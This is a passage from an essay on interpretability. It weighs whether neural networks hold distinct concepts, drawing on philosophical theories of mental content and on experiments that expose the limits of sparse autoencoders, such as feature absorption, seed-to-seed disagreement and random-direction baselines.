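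Halving the values to 1.5, 2 and 2.5 gives the right activation, but none of them now matches what a circuit reads. Halving the lengths of the dictionary's directions instead would keep the original values. In both cases, though, the bear circuit's input of 5 appears to consist of 2.5 from the bear entry, 0.9 from size and 1.6 from furriness, so a circuit that reads one direction looks as though it combines three features. With only animals in the dictionary, the size circuit would appear to have a thousand small connections, and with only attributes, each animal circuit would appear to have fifty.

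Some participants objected that this model has no separate concept of an elephant. Because an elephant consists entirely of its attributes, the model can't distinguish a tiny, furry, pink elephant without a trunk from a rabbit with the same attributes. On this view, the attributes are the real features, and listing "elephant" is a mistake, like listing "red triangle" when the network has "red" and "triangle". Sparsity encourages this mistake because the penalty is lower for one active entry than for two.

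The proposer conceded that an elephant in this model can't have arbitrary attribute values. But the model can still add "tiny" to "elephant". In fifty dimensions, the elephant direction typically overlaps with a given attribute direction by about 1/√50, or 0.14. A circuit for elephant facts will therefore still respond, and a circuit for tininess will read the added value plus a small contribution from the elephant direction. The model can do this only with on the order of √50, or about seven, attributes at once. The proposer replied that a similar limit applies when feature directions are random.

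Another participant imagined fine-tuning the model to learn which animals' names score well in Scrabble. New circuits might then recognise an elephant by its old attributes plus its Scrabble score, while an older circuit for "afraid of mice" would still use only the old attributes. The old and new circuits would then have no elephant feature in common. If the model instead had some representation of an elephant that remained after we removed every fact about elephants, both could use it.

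The proposer answered that feature directions can drift in any model. Fine-tuning might move an ordinary elephant direction slightly to reduce interference, while older circuits still read the old one. A good interpretability tool should then report two related features. The proposer also suggested giving each animal a random component in fifty more dimensions, so that an elephant would be more than its attributes. They expected the dictionary problem to remain but had not checked this carefully.

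I think the objection shows that this elephant is not causally separable from its attributes, but it could still play a part in the model's computation. If a circuit reads the elephant direction, describing that circuit in terms of fifty attributes makes a simple calculation look complicated, as describing it neuron by neuron would. The example is hypothetical, though, and the participants did not show that any real language model has this arrangement.

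The same could be true of dog heads and car fronts. One neuron in the next layer might read d + c, perhaps to help rule out teapots, while other neurons read d and c separately. "Dog head or car front" would then be one feature for one circuit and two features for the others.

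## Is telling two things apart enough for having two concepts?

So far, "concept" has meant little more than a feature that a network can separate from others and perhaps use. Philosophers usually require more. They have also argued for about forty years over whether a mental symbol triggered by two kinds of thing means one of them or "one or the other". This puzzle resembles that of the unit that responds to both dog heads and car fronts.

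### Sorting without concepts

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19°C distinguishes cold rooms from warm ones. Few people would say it has concepts of cold and warmth, because it can't do anything else with the distinction. It can't represent that yesterday was cold or that soup should be warm. A pigeon that pecks one key for pictures of trees and another for all other pictures is a harder case, particularly if it also sorts pictures it has never seen. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, animal researchers who ask whether an animal has a concept often want to know whether its responses extend to a whole category in this way. Philosophers and psychologists tend to add that a concept must be usable in thinking, and many also require that it combine freely with other concepts.

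People can also tell things apart without having concepts of them. English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as different sounds, so they don't confuse "rake" with "lake", but someone who has never thought about speech sounds may have no representation of /r/ to reason with. Conversely, someone can have two concepts of one thing. Babylonian astronomers had two concepts of Venus without realising that both referred to it.

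A single concept can also cover two things that nobody can yet distinguish, as "jade" did before chemists could separate jadeite from nephrite. In *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*, Votsis describes similar cases from the history of science. Physicists split the classical concept of mass into rest mass, which is the same for all observers, and relativistic mass, which depends on the observer. It would be odd to say earlier physicists had both concepts and confused them, since none of their measurements required the distinction. The one-concept side makes a similar claim about a network whose training data never show dog heads and car fronts together.

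Carrying information about something is a weaker condition than sorting it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that a system's states can have high mutual information with something in the environment without representing it, if nothing in the system uses those states as being about it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of representing it, which is why a faulty thermometer can be wrong about the temperature and a rock can't.

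The thermometer also combines two features in one number. The height of its mercury column depends on both temperature and atmospheric pressure, and the same tube could serve as a pressure gauge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the tube's function determines which of the two it measures. A decoder's accuracy on temperature and on pressure would not show which one that is.

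### Horses, and cows on dark nights

Suppose a symbol, X, occurs in someone's mind when they see a horse, and also when they see a cow on a dark night. Intuitively, X means "horse" and the person has mistaken the cow for a horse. But if X means whatever causes it, then X means "horse or cow on a dark night", and the person has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor's 1984 paper "Semantics, Wisconsin Style" made this puzzle famous as the *disjunction problem*. A solution has to separate the causes that fix X's meaning from those that don't, without appealing to what the person already means or intends, because meaning is what the theory is supposed to explain.

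"Dog head or car front" is a disjunction of the same kind. But in the horse example, everyone agrees that X means "horse" and the difficulty is explaining why, whereas the shared unit may in fact mean the disjunction. The three best-known solutions come from Fred Dretske, Fodor and Ruth Millikan. None of them wrote about this unit, so what follows extends their theories to a new case.

Dretske (1981, 1988) appealed to learning. A teacher trains the learner until X has acquired the function of responding to horses. After that, a cow that triggers X triggers it falsely. One objection is that learning has no clear end. Another, from Fodor, is that X would also have occurred if the learner had met a cow on a dark night just before the training ended, so we could equally say that the learner had acquired a symbol for "horse or cow on a dark night". Replying that the teacher meant horses would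 use the teacher's thoughts to explain the learner's.

A network's training often has a clear end, when the weights stop changing, so the first objection is weaker for networks, although many language models are trained a second time with a different objective. But the shared unit responded to both dog heads and car fronts during training, and training preserved both responses. On Dretske's account, the unit taken alone therefore means "dog head or car front", and neither response is an error. If the training photographs had included dogs but no cars, and the unit had begun responding to cars only after training, it would mean "dog head". ImageNet's labels don't change this, because they record that the teacher wanted the final outputs to separate dogs from cars, but don't specify what any unit in the middle should detect.

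Fodor's own solution was *asymmetric dependence*. Cows trigger X only because people mistake them for horses. If horses stopped triggering X, cows would stop too, but if cows stopped, horses would still trigger it. X means "horse" because the other links depend on the link with horses and not the reverse. Critics object that an electrode in the brain could trigger X whether or not horses did. Jade is also a problem, because when people couldn't tell jadeite from nephrite, breaking the symbol's link with either mineral would have broken its link with the other, so there was no asymmetry to fix the meaning. Others ask why the link with cows should depend on the link with horses unless X already means "horse".

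Asymmetric dependence suggests an experiment on the dog-and-car unit. We could remove the weights that carry evidence of dog heads to the unit and show the network a car, then restore them, remove the car weights and show it a dog. If the unit responds both times, the two links are independent. The unit then can't mean "dog head", because car fronts trigger it without the dog link, and it can't mean "car front" for the same reason. The only candidate left is "dog head or car front", if a disjunction can be the subject of a causal law at all. The whiskers and shiny car fronts that Olah and colleagues found in the pictures for unit 55 suggest separate links. If removing one set of weights stopped both responses, the unit would more likely be detecting some visual detail that dogs and cars share.

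Millikan holds that the behaviour of whatever uses a signal fixes the signal's meaning. David Papineau explains her view in *Teleosemantics* with monkeys that run into the trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. She calls the monkey that gives the alarm the *producer* and the monkey that responds the *consumer*. The first call means "leopard" because running into a tree helps the consumer survive when a leopard is near.

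According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to theories that base meaning on function is that functions are too indefinite to fix a meaning. When a frog snaps at a passing fly, the state in its brain could mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", and its snapping is consistent with all three. In an online discussion titled *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan went further and said that no available theory based on information or function picks out content as precise as what we ordinarily attribute to thoughts.

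In a neural network, the consumers are the later layers. In the difference code, they can raise the scores for the dog categories when h is positive and for the car categories when h is negative. The single number then carries two messages. If the later layers use a unit only to lower the score for "teapot", it carries one message, which fits "dog head or car front". A unit with several consumers may carry one message to some of them and two to others. The frog's problem remains, since a positive h could mean "dog head", "dog-like shape" or "whatever usually goes with the dog categories". But on each reading, positive and negative h call for different responses. I think this makes Millikan's approach more useful here than for the original puzzle, because we can count a signal's messages without knowing exactly what each one means.

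A related difficulty is deciding which cause of a unit's activation the unit represents. A dog causes a pattern of pixels, which activates the unit, so why does the unit mean "dog head" and not "this pattern of pixels"? Roche and Sober argue in *Disjunction and Distality* that a theory of mental content must solve this problem together with the disjunction problem, and they call the combined challenge "the hard problem". Fodor's theory has trouble with it because, if dogs activated the unit only through a single pattern of pixels, the link between dogs and the unit would depend on the link between the pattern and the unit, and the theory would imply that the unit means the pattern. But whether we describe the inputs as animals and machines or as two kinds of pattern matters little for deciding if the network has one concept or two, provided the later layers treat them differently.

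### Driving a car on the moon

None of the three solutions requires the symbol to combine with others. Gareth Evans proposed such a requirement, known as the *generality constraint*, in 1982. As *The generality of particular thought* states it, someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F, for a reasonable range of things and properties. For example, someone who can think that the dog is muddy and the car is new should also be able to think that the car is muddy and the dog is new. The thermostat fails this requirement because it can apply only "cold" or "warm", and only to the room it is in.

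Philosophers disagree about how strict the constraint should be. *The generality of particular thought* argues against a strong version and for a weaker one. In *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, Carruthers (2009) argues that some versions are ill-motivated and that the others support the claim that invertebrates have concepts. *Do honeybees have concepts?* (Aguilera Dreyse, 2011) responds to his work from 2004 and 2006, which credited honeybees with concepts, and argues that honeybees don't meet the constraint. Elisabeth Camp (2009) suggests a distinction of degree, in which people can recombine their concepts spontaneously, while many other animals recombine theirs systematically but in a more limited way.

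Recombination can also work in only one direction. A creature might be able to apply the property F to new things, yet be unable to think of *a* without thinking of it as F. Similarly, the hypothetical language model with fifty attributes and a thousand animals can apply the size direction to houses as well as to animals, but it cannot represent an elephant without also representing an elephant's size and furriness.

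The defender of the one-concept side in the 2022 exchange relied on a version of the constraint when giving the example of driving a car on the moon. He or she argued that simple systems can get by with mixed features within a narrow context. A system that had mixed up "car" with "road" could still use a car successfully on ordinary roads. The defender concluded that a network with too many bottlenecks to combine its features freely would not reach human-level generality, but conceded that parts of the human brain are narrow and specialised too.

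The other side replied that some features can never occur together, and one participant gave examples besides nouns and verbs. A token either begins a multi-token word or doesn't, and a photograph of a fixed size can fit only so many objects. The participant didn't know what it would mean to go beyond the training data in such cases.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different pairs of features. Evans's constraint requires only a reasonable range of combinations, so "noun" and "verb" don't need to combine within one word. "Car" and "moon" do need to combine, as do "dog head" and "car front". Astronauts drove a rover on the moon in 1971, so any large collection of text describes it. The difference code can't represent a dog in front of a car, so it would fail even a weak version of the constraint.

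Superposition can still allow free recombination. Planning to drive on the moon involves only a handful of features, and the bounds of Garg and colleagues show that a wide enough layer can store any small set of active features in overlapping directions and still recover each one. The number of features active at once is limited, but no particular pair has to be excluded. The moon argument is therefore a reason to use a wider layer rather than a code in which two combinable features cancel. It doesn't show that a general system needs a separate axis for each feature.

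A layer could also keep every feature perfectly separable and still fail Evans's constraint. If it adds up directions for "dog", "car" and "muddy", the sum shows that all three are present, but not whether the dog or the car is muddy. To represent that one is muddy and the other isn't, the network must link properties to things, for instance by storing each thing's properties at a different position in the image or the text.

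### Criteria for networks

Some philosophers have adapted these ideas into tests that researchers could run on a network. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a language model into the part before an activation and the part after it, and proposes that the activations represent a property of the input when three conditions hold:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
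- *Use*: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: an activation can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding presents these conditions as building blocks that most theories of representation share, and doesn't claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. Probes provide evidence about the first condition, and interventions about the second. The third is that the activation can misrepresent an input, which neither the recovery criterion nor a successful swap requires. An activation misrepresents an input if it leads the rest of the model to treat the input as having a property it lacks. In one of Harding's hypothetical examples, the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To evaluate this explanation, we need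 to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a word as a verb, and to do so wrongly. The explanation would gain support if changing the activation to represent "waltzes" as a noun made BERT accept the sentence.

The third condition can matter a great deal for the difference code, in which a photograph with both a dog head and a car front is coded as if it contained neither. If such photographs never occurred in training, the network has not malfunctioned when it fails on them, because only its inputs have changed. Harding allows that misrepresentation can arise in this way, but notes that some theories of function would deny it. On those theories, the predicted failure on mixed photographs would not count as an error.

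*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts an information condition nearly identical to Harding's and a closely related condition on use. Unlike Harding, it argues that a general account shouldn't tie representation to a particular task. It also drops the misrepresentation condition, which Harding included because representing a property should help explain a model's successes and misrepresenting it should help explain failures. The paper replies that neither representing nor misrepresenting explains anything alone, so the possibility of misrepresentation needn't be part of the test.

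With or without the third condition, Harding's criteria don't solve the disjunction problem for a whole layer. The researcher has to propose a property before testing it. A layer could meet the criteria for representing "dog head", "car front" and also "dog head or car front", if different later neurons used each of them. The criteria can rule out a proposed concept, but when several concepts meet them, they don't establish which one is the network's own.

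How many concepts a network has also depends on what we count. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post by a philosopher of mind, recommends separating the *vehicle* of a representation from its *content*. The vehicle is the thing inside the network that does the representing, such as a unit or a direction in activation space, and the content is what it represents, such as a dog head. According to the post, researchers use "feature" for both. Olah and colleagues mostly use it for something inside the network, and Elhage and colleagues mostly for something in the input.

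If we count units, the difference code has one vehicle, the shared unit. If we count the ranges of values that later layers respond to, it has two vehicles in that unit. It has two contents if the later layers use the sign of h to tell dogs from cars. Part of the 2022 dispute arose because "a single feature" referred first to the shared unit and then to what the unit stood for. A reader of the post added that interpretability researchers must also draw a subtler distinction, between features found through their local statistics and features found through their effect on the whole computation. Defining features by irreducibility fits the first approach, and Millikan's focus on consumers supports the second.

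### Knowledge without a feature

All these criteria assume that any knowledge a network has is represented by something inside it. An interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity, has questioned this assumption. The researcher accepts that networks store many features as directions, which the evidence supports well, but questions the *strong feature hypothesis*, the claim that all of a network's computation consists of such features and that people can understand each of them separately.

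The argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that not all computation needs explicit representation. If we explain how someone chooses a legal chess move by saying that they consult a mental picture of the board, we then have to explain how they choose a legal move on the mental board, which is nearly the same problem. The explanation must eventually end with processes that produce legal moves without consulting another picture. A network might therefore have what Dennett called a *tacit* representation of the rule that knights move in an L, with no direction that stands for the rule.

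Another example is AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Its network rates positions, and researchers can read some information about a position's strength directly from the network. But if AlphaZero prefers move A to move B because a long search found better results after A, that reason may not be written down anywhere in the program. The researcher also mentions animals, many of which behave as though they were maximising their number of descendants, although nothing in them represents that goal.

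The researcher uses tree search only to prove that tacit computation exists, and agrees that it is a poor guide to ordinary language models, which have no such search built in. The researcher would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, and also concedes that the choice of A over B must appear explicitly somewhere, because the program acts on it. The researcher half expects the objection that hardly anyone believes the strong hypothesis, and answers that some research plans depend on it anyway, such as the plan to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe. Finally, we could reserve the word "representation" for explicit cases. Then animals don't represent the goal of having descendants, but they still pursue it, so a complete list of a system's representations could leave out something important about its behaviour.

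The argument applies more strongly to rules and goals than to dog heads and car fronts. A rule about knights can be stored entirely in the weights, but the weights are the same for every photograph, so they can't record whether a particular one contains a dog. If InceptionV1 labels a spaniel and a sports car differently, the activations of every complete layer between the input and the label must differ too. But they can differ without any direction representing "dog head". One set of neurons might detect fur, another floppy ears and a third wet noses, and each of the hundred or so dog categories might use a different combination of them. A linear probe could find a "dog head" direction by adding up these cues, even if no later neuron responded to their sum. The network would then distinguish dogs from cars very well without having a general concept of a dog head.

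## If a dictionary rebuilds the activations, are its entries the network's concepts?

Probes and swaps can only test features that a researcher has already thought of. To find features without naming them first, many researchers use SAEs, the sparse autoencoders that turned up the circles of days and months in GPT-2. An SAE takes an activation h and computes

z = σ(Eh + a)

ĥ = Dz + b

Each entry of z is the value of one *latent*, and there are usually many more latents than entries in h. The function σ, often a ReLU, sets most of them to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one latent, and these directions together form the *dictionary*. The reconstruction ĥ is the sum of the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a constant b. Training adjusts E, D, a and b to make

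‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

as small as possible on average. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, and λ sets its strength. The directions normally have length 1, since training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the values smaller. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each input.

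If a layer adds up a few feature directions for each input, those directions give a sparse way to rebuild its activations. But the objective used to train the dictionary doesn't depend on which features the input has, or on what later layers do with the activation.

### Perfect reconstruction, wrong features

Researchers usually measure reconstruction by *explained variance*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error of ĥ to the variance of h. The formula resembles the R² of the recovery criterion, but it compares activations, not feature values. In the difference code, a dictionary with the directions 1 and −1 rebuilds h exactly for every photograph. When a photograph contains both a dog head and a car front, h is 0, so no latent is active even though both features are present. In the sum code, a single latent rebuilds h exactly, but no decoder can distinguish a dog from a car.

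Good reconstruction doesn't determine the dictionary's entries either. For any layer, an SAE could have two latents per neuron, ReLU(h₁) and ReLU(−h₁) for the first neuron and so on. This dictionary would rebuild every activation exactly, but its entries would just be the polysemantic neurons we started with. The method therefore depends on sparsity to single out the right dictionary.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. When all features were equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example,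 matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, plain TopK, found 99.9% of the directions.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%. Nearly all the features they found were the most common ones. The test is hard because 20 log(3,200/20) is about 100, which puts the layer near the limit for sparse optimisation. But TopK's success in the first setting shows that the directions were recoverable there. The activations also fitted the additive model exactly, so the failures can't be due to curves or other structure that an SAE isn't built to describe.

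### Red triangles

The sparsity penalty can also favor combinations of concepts, such as the "red triangle" from the argument about elephants. Suppose a network has one direction for "red" and another for "triangle", both of length 1 and at right angles. An SAE with a latent for each rebuilds a red triangle with two latents of value 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a latent along the diagonal between them uses one latent of value √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is the same, so the objective favors the diagonal latent, even though the network has no separate direction for "red triangle".

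*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger version with three colors and three shapes. Six latents, one for each color and each shape, can describe every colored shape with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. The larger dictionary looks more detailed but contains no new information.

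Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that combinations can also displace real features. Suppose an SAE has three latents for three features, and the first two often occur together. Using the third latent for their combination reduces the sparsity penalty by about 0.59λ each time they do. But the SAE can then no longer rebuild the third feature, which adds an error of 1 and removes a penalty of λ each time that feature occurs. With λ = 0.1, the swap lowers the loss if the combination is more than roughly 15 times as common as the third feature. The resulting dictionary lists the combination as a single feature and omits the third feature.

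Till used this argument to reinterpret a finding by researchers at Anthropic. Their SAEs had hundreds of latents for the word "the" in particular contexts, such as mathematical prose or physics writing, and larger SAEs divided the contexts further. The researchers suggested that the network's own features might be even more finely divided. Till thought it more likely that the network represents "the" and the topic separately and that the SAEs had combined them. A reader of the post supported this with a toy model in which the SAE found only combinations of the individual features.

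Till proposed an extra penalty on latents with similar directions. In another reader's quick trial, the penalty lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828. But it assumes that the network's own directions are nearly at right angles, and we have seen that correlated features can overlap usefully.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) examines how latents combine in language models. If "yellow" and "shovel" have their own latents, the phrase "yellow shovel" should keep the latents for "shovel" and add those for "yellow". Sufficiently wide SAEs behaved like this on artificial activations. For real models, the researchers built 200 sequences of phrases by adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and compared the latents active on the noun itself. How much the set of active latents changed differed substantially from how much people would say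 the concept had changed. The SAE may not be the only cause, since the network's own representation of "shovel" may also change when an adjective comes before it.

### Latents that fall silent and latents that multiply

When one feature is a special case of another, the penalty can make a latent stop responding to some of the inputs it seems to stand for. David Chanin and colleagues named this *absorption*, and Shi and colleagues give a short derivation. Let w₁ be the direction for "contains an animal" and w₂ the direction for "contains a dog", at right angles and of length 1. Every photograph with a dog also contains an animal, so the activation is 0, w₁ or w₁ + w₂. Consider an SAE with two latents and an adjustable number δ between 0 and 1:

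z₁ = ReLU((w₁ − δw₂) · h), with direction w₁

z₂ = ReLU(w₂ · h), with direction w₂ + δw₁

For a photograph of a dog, z₁ is 1 − δ and z₂ is 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂.

This is exact for every δ, but the penalty for the photograph is λ(2 − δ), which falls as δ increases.

| The photograph contains | Activation | Latents (z₁, z₂) at δ = 0 | Latents (z₁, z₂) at δ = 1 |
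|---|---|---|---|
| no animal | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| an animal other than a dog | w₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| a dog | w₁ + w₂ | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

At δ = 1, the "animal" latent responds to every animal except dogs. A researcher who looked only at the photographs that activate it most would see many kinds of animals and conclude that it detects animals. The second direction grows longer than 1 in this example, but even if we rescale it to length 1, the penalty for a dog falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ. The two directions are at right angles, so there is no superposition and the problem comes entirely from the SAE.

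Chanin and colleagues found that in Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, one latent responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", while another responded to "short" itself. Switching off the second latent lowered the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits (the units of raw output scores), while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the second latent's direction that lay along a probe for the letter S. The latent for "short" therefore encoded the fact that the word begins with S, in place of the first latent. Across many SAEs, the average absorption rate reached about 35%, although this figure depends on hand-chosen thresholds and covers only first letters.

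Bart Bussmann and colleagues reduced absorption with *Matryoshka* SAEs, in which the first part of the dictionary must rebuild the activation on its own. This keeps general latents active on inputs that more specific latents also cover. The first-letter absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and explained variance fell by two percentage points. However, this design builds a hierarchy into the dictionary, so finding one there is not evidence that the network has one.

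An SAE can also divide one feature among many latents. Makelov and colleagues (2025) constructed data with only two underlying features by drawing points equally often from two round clouds in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary with two, for every penalty strength up to about 7. More data would not change this, because the construction does not depend on the sample. The larger dictionary probably has a lower loss because it can approximate a point's position within its cloud, which reduces the squared error, while two latents can only indicate which cloud the point belongs to.

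In GPT-2, the same researchers found at least ten latents for one two-valued property, the order in which two names appear in a sentence. Most of these latents responded to different, seemingly arbitrary groups of prompts. These groups could in principle have separate roles in the network, but Shi and colleagues knew of no study showing this. We therefore cannot infer how many concepts a network has from the number of latents in a dictionary.

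### What would make the dictionary unique

Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if an unlimited amount of data would determine it. Some ambiguity is harmless. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the exact symmetries of an SAE are reordering its latents and rescaling them by positive numbers, and neither changes what a latent responds to. Ambiguity is serious when two quite different sets of concepts explain the same activations.

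Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat concepts as hidden variables that generate the activations. In their simplest example, the activation has only two possible values, u and v, which are equally common. One explanation is that there are two equally common concepts, one that always gives u and one that always gives v. Another is that concept a is present three-quarters of the time and gives u with probability ⅔, while concept b is present the rest of the time and always gives v. Both explanations produce u half the time, since ¾ × ⅔ = ½, so no number of activations can distinguish them. Yet if we observe v, we can be certain which concept is present under the first explanation, while a and b are equally likely under the second.

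Squires and Ravikumar prove that this kind of ambiguity disappears if every candidate explanation is a reversible function of the concepts followed by the same fixed kind of noise. Two explanations of the same activations then differ essentially by a reversible recoding of the concepts. This still allows many recodings, including the one from (d, c) to (c, d XOR c). Their intersection theorem describes the remaining ambiguity as the recodings that fit both the assumptions about how the concepts are distributed and those about how they produce activations.

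For example, suppose d and c are independent, both follow the standard normal distribution, and the layer combines them linearly. Rotating the pair (d, c) doesn't change its distribution, and a different set of weights can produce the same activations from the rotated pair. So we can't tell from the activations whether the network's features are d and c or, after rescaling, d + c and d − c. SAEs might do better because sparse features are far from normally distributed, so rotating them changes their distribution.

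The results for SAEs are less encouraging. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis by Cui and colleagues (2025) in which the best possible SAE recovers the true features only under strict sparsity conditions. Tang and colleagues (2026) proved that the SAE objective can have several solutions, and linked their geometry to absorption and to latents that never activate. These theorems apply to idealised activations, so they don't imply that every trained SAE has these faults. Likewise, a positive theorem supports a claim about a real network only if the network meets the theorem's assumptions.

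### Larger dictionaries and new seeds

Leask and colleagues asked whether trained SAEs find *canonical* units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't divide into smaller ones). They tested completeness by *stitching*, or adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same activations. If a new latent lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, it adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it raises the error, the two dictionaries overlap and the stitched SAE includes the same information twice. In that case, the researchers could use the latent to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

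They stitched together SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents, all trained on one layer of GPT-2. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they treated a latent as new if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Shi and colleagues report that adding all the new latents lowered the mean squared error by about 10%. Some of the remaining latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller ones, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

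Leask and colleagues tested whether latents were atomic by training a *meta-SAE* on the directions of another SAE's latents. The meta-SAE rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions from about four of its 2,304 latents, explaining 55% of the directions' variance. For example, a latent for Einstein decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

This fits the "red triangle" account but doesn't prove it. A meta-SAE has the same biases as any other SAE, and it left almost half of the variance unexplained. A direction may also be a sum of other directions and still be the direction some circuit uses, as with the elephant made of attributes. The test rebuilt directions without intervening on the network, so it couldn't show which description the network uses.

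Uniqueness is easier to test, because a researcher can train the same SAE twice from different random starting weights, or *seeds*. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two such SAEs to maximize the pairs' overall similarity. They did this once using encoder weights and once using dictionary directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42% of them. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

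Leask and colleagues had found much better agreement in a control experiment, in which 94% of one SAE's latents had a close match in another. But the control used dictionaries of only 3,072 latents, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. They also found more agreement among SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty than among TopK SAEs, and attributed the earlier high figures for GPT-2 to these differences in dictionary size and SAE type. The matching rule probably explains little. Leask and colleagues compared only dictionary directions, but Paulo and Belrose's share of matches barely changed when they just looked for each latent's nearest neighbor.

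Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted its activity well. Yet its cosine similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would have had no reason to suspect that such a latent could exist. So a clear description of a latent doesn't show that the latent is one of the network's own units.

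### Dictionaries that hardly move

Korznikov and colleagues also asked how much of an SAE's success depends on what it learns. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B under three separate constraints. The first kept the dictionary directions fixed at their random starting values, and the second kept the encoder weights fixed at theirs. The third let each dictionary direction move only as far as its cosine similarity to its starting value stayed at 0.8 or more.

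The handicapped SAEs came close to the ordinary ones on the standard tests. They scored 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 on predicting the latents' activity from written descriptions, and 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting named concepts with a few latents. The same experiments produced the near-tie on editing facts about cities. Scores like these don't show that an SAE has found the network's features, because if they did, random directions should have done far worse.

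The third handicap is milder than it sounds. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given feature direction, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still reach 0.6 with the feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This version may therefore have learned a good deal about the features. Its success shows that the usual scores can't distinguish a dictionary whose entries match the feature directions from one whose entries are only partly aligned with them, but it doesn't show that learning is unnecessary. Shi and colleagues note that some more specific tests of control over a task did separate trained dictionaries from these baselines.

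People can find meaning in random directions too. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed annotators the sentences that produced the highest values along various directions in the language model BERT. The annotators reported a pattern in 80% of cases for the model's own coordinates and in 82% for random directions, but in only 14% for sentences picked at random. Sentences with high values along the same direction tend to have something in common, whether or not the network uses that direction.

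### Curves in pieces and missing latents

Some latents may describe only part of a larger unit, like the ten latents along the curve for character counts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies this more generally. An SAE could describe a curve with a small, fixed group of latents whose values vary together as the activation moves along it (*capture*, in the paper's terms). The SAE could also cover the curve in pieces, with different latents active in different places (*shattering*) or with many redundant latents overlapping (*dilution*).

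Shi and colleagues built artificial activations from known curves and surfaces in 128 dimensions and trained SAEs with 512 latents on them. The SAEs captured these shapes best when about four latents were active at a time, and worse with fewer or more. On Llama 3.1 8B, they tried five kinds of SAE, two dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. They report that the explained variance kept rising as they allowed more latents per curve, well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupied, which indicates that the curve was diluted across many latents. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs used some latents for particular decades and others for particular final digits.

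Bhalla and colleagues argue that this would explain some of the disagreement between seeds. A curve can be cut into pieces in many equally good ways, so two SAEs may cut it differently and both be accurate. To reassemble the pieces, they looked at which latents tend to be active together or to exclude one another. This separated the groups for colors, days and temperatures in Llama, while comparing the latents' directions did not. Under this view, a single latent is too small to count as a concept, but a group of latents may be large enough.

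Dictionaries can also miss concepts that the network has. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary lacked latents for some London boroughs that the model could name. Only about 12 million of its latents were ever active, and the researchers expected they had found only a tiny fraction of the model's features. A missing latent is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks a concept, particularly a rare one.

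### What is stable across dictionaries

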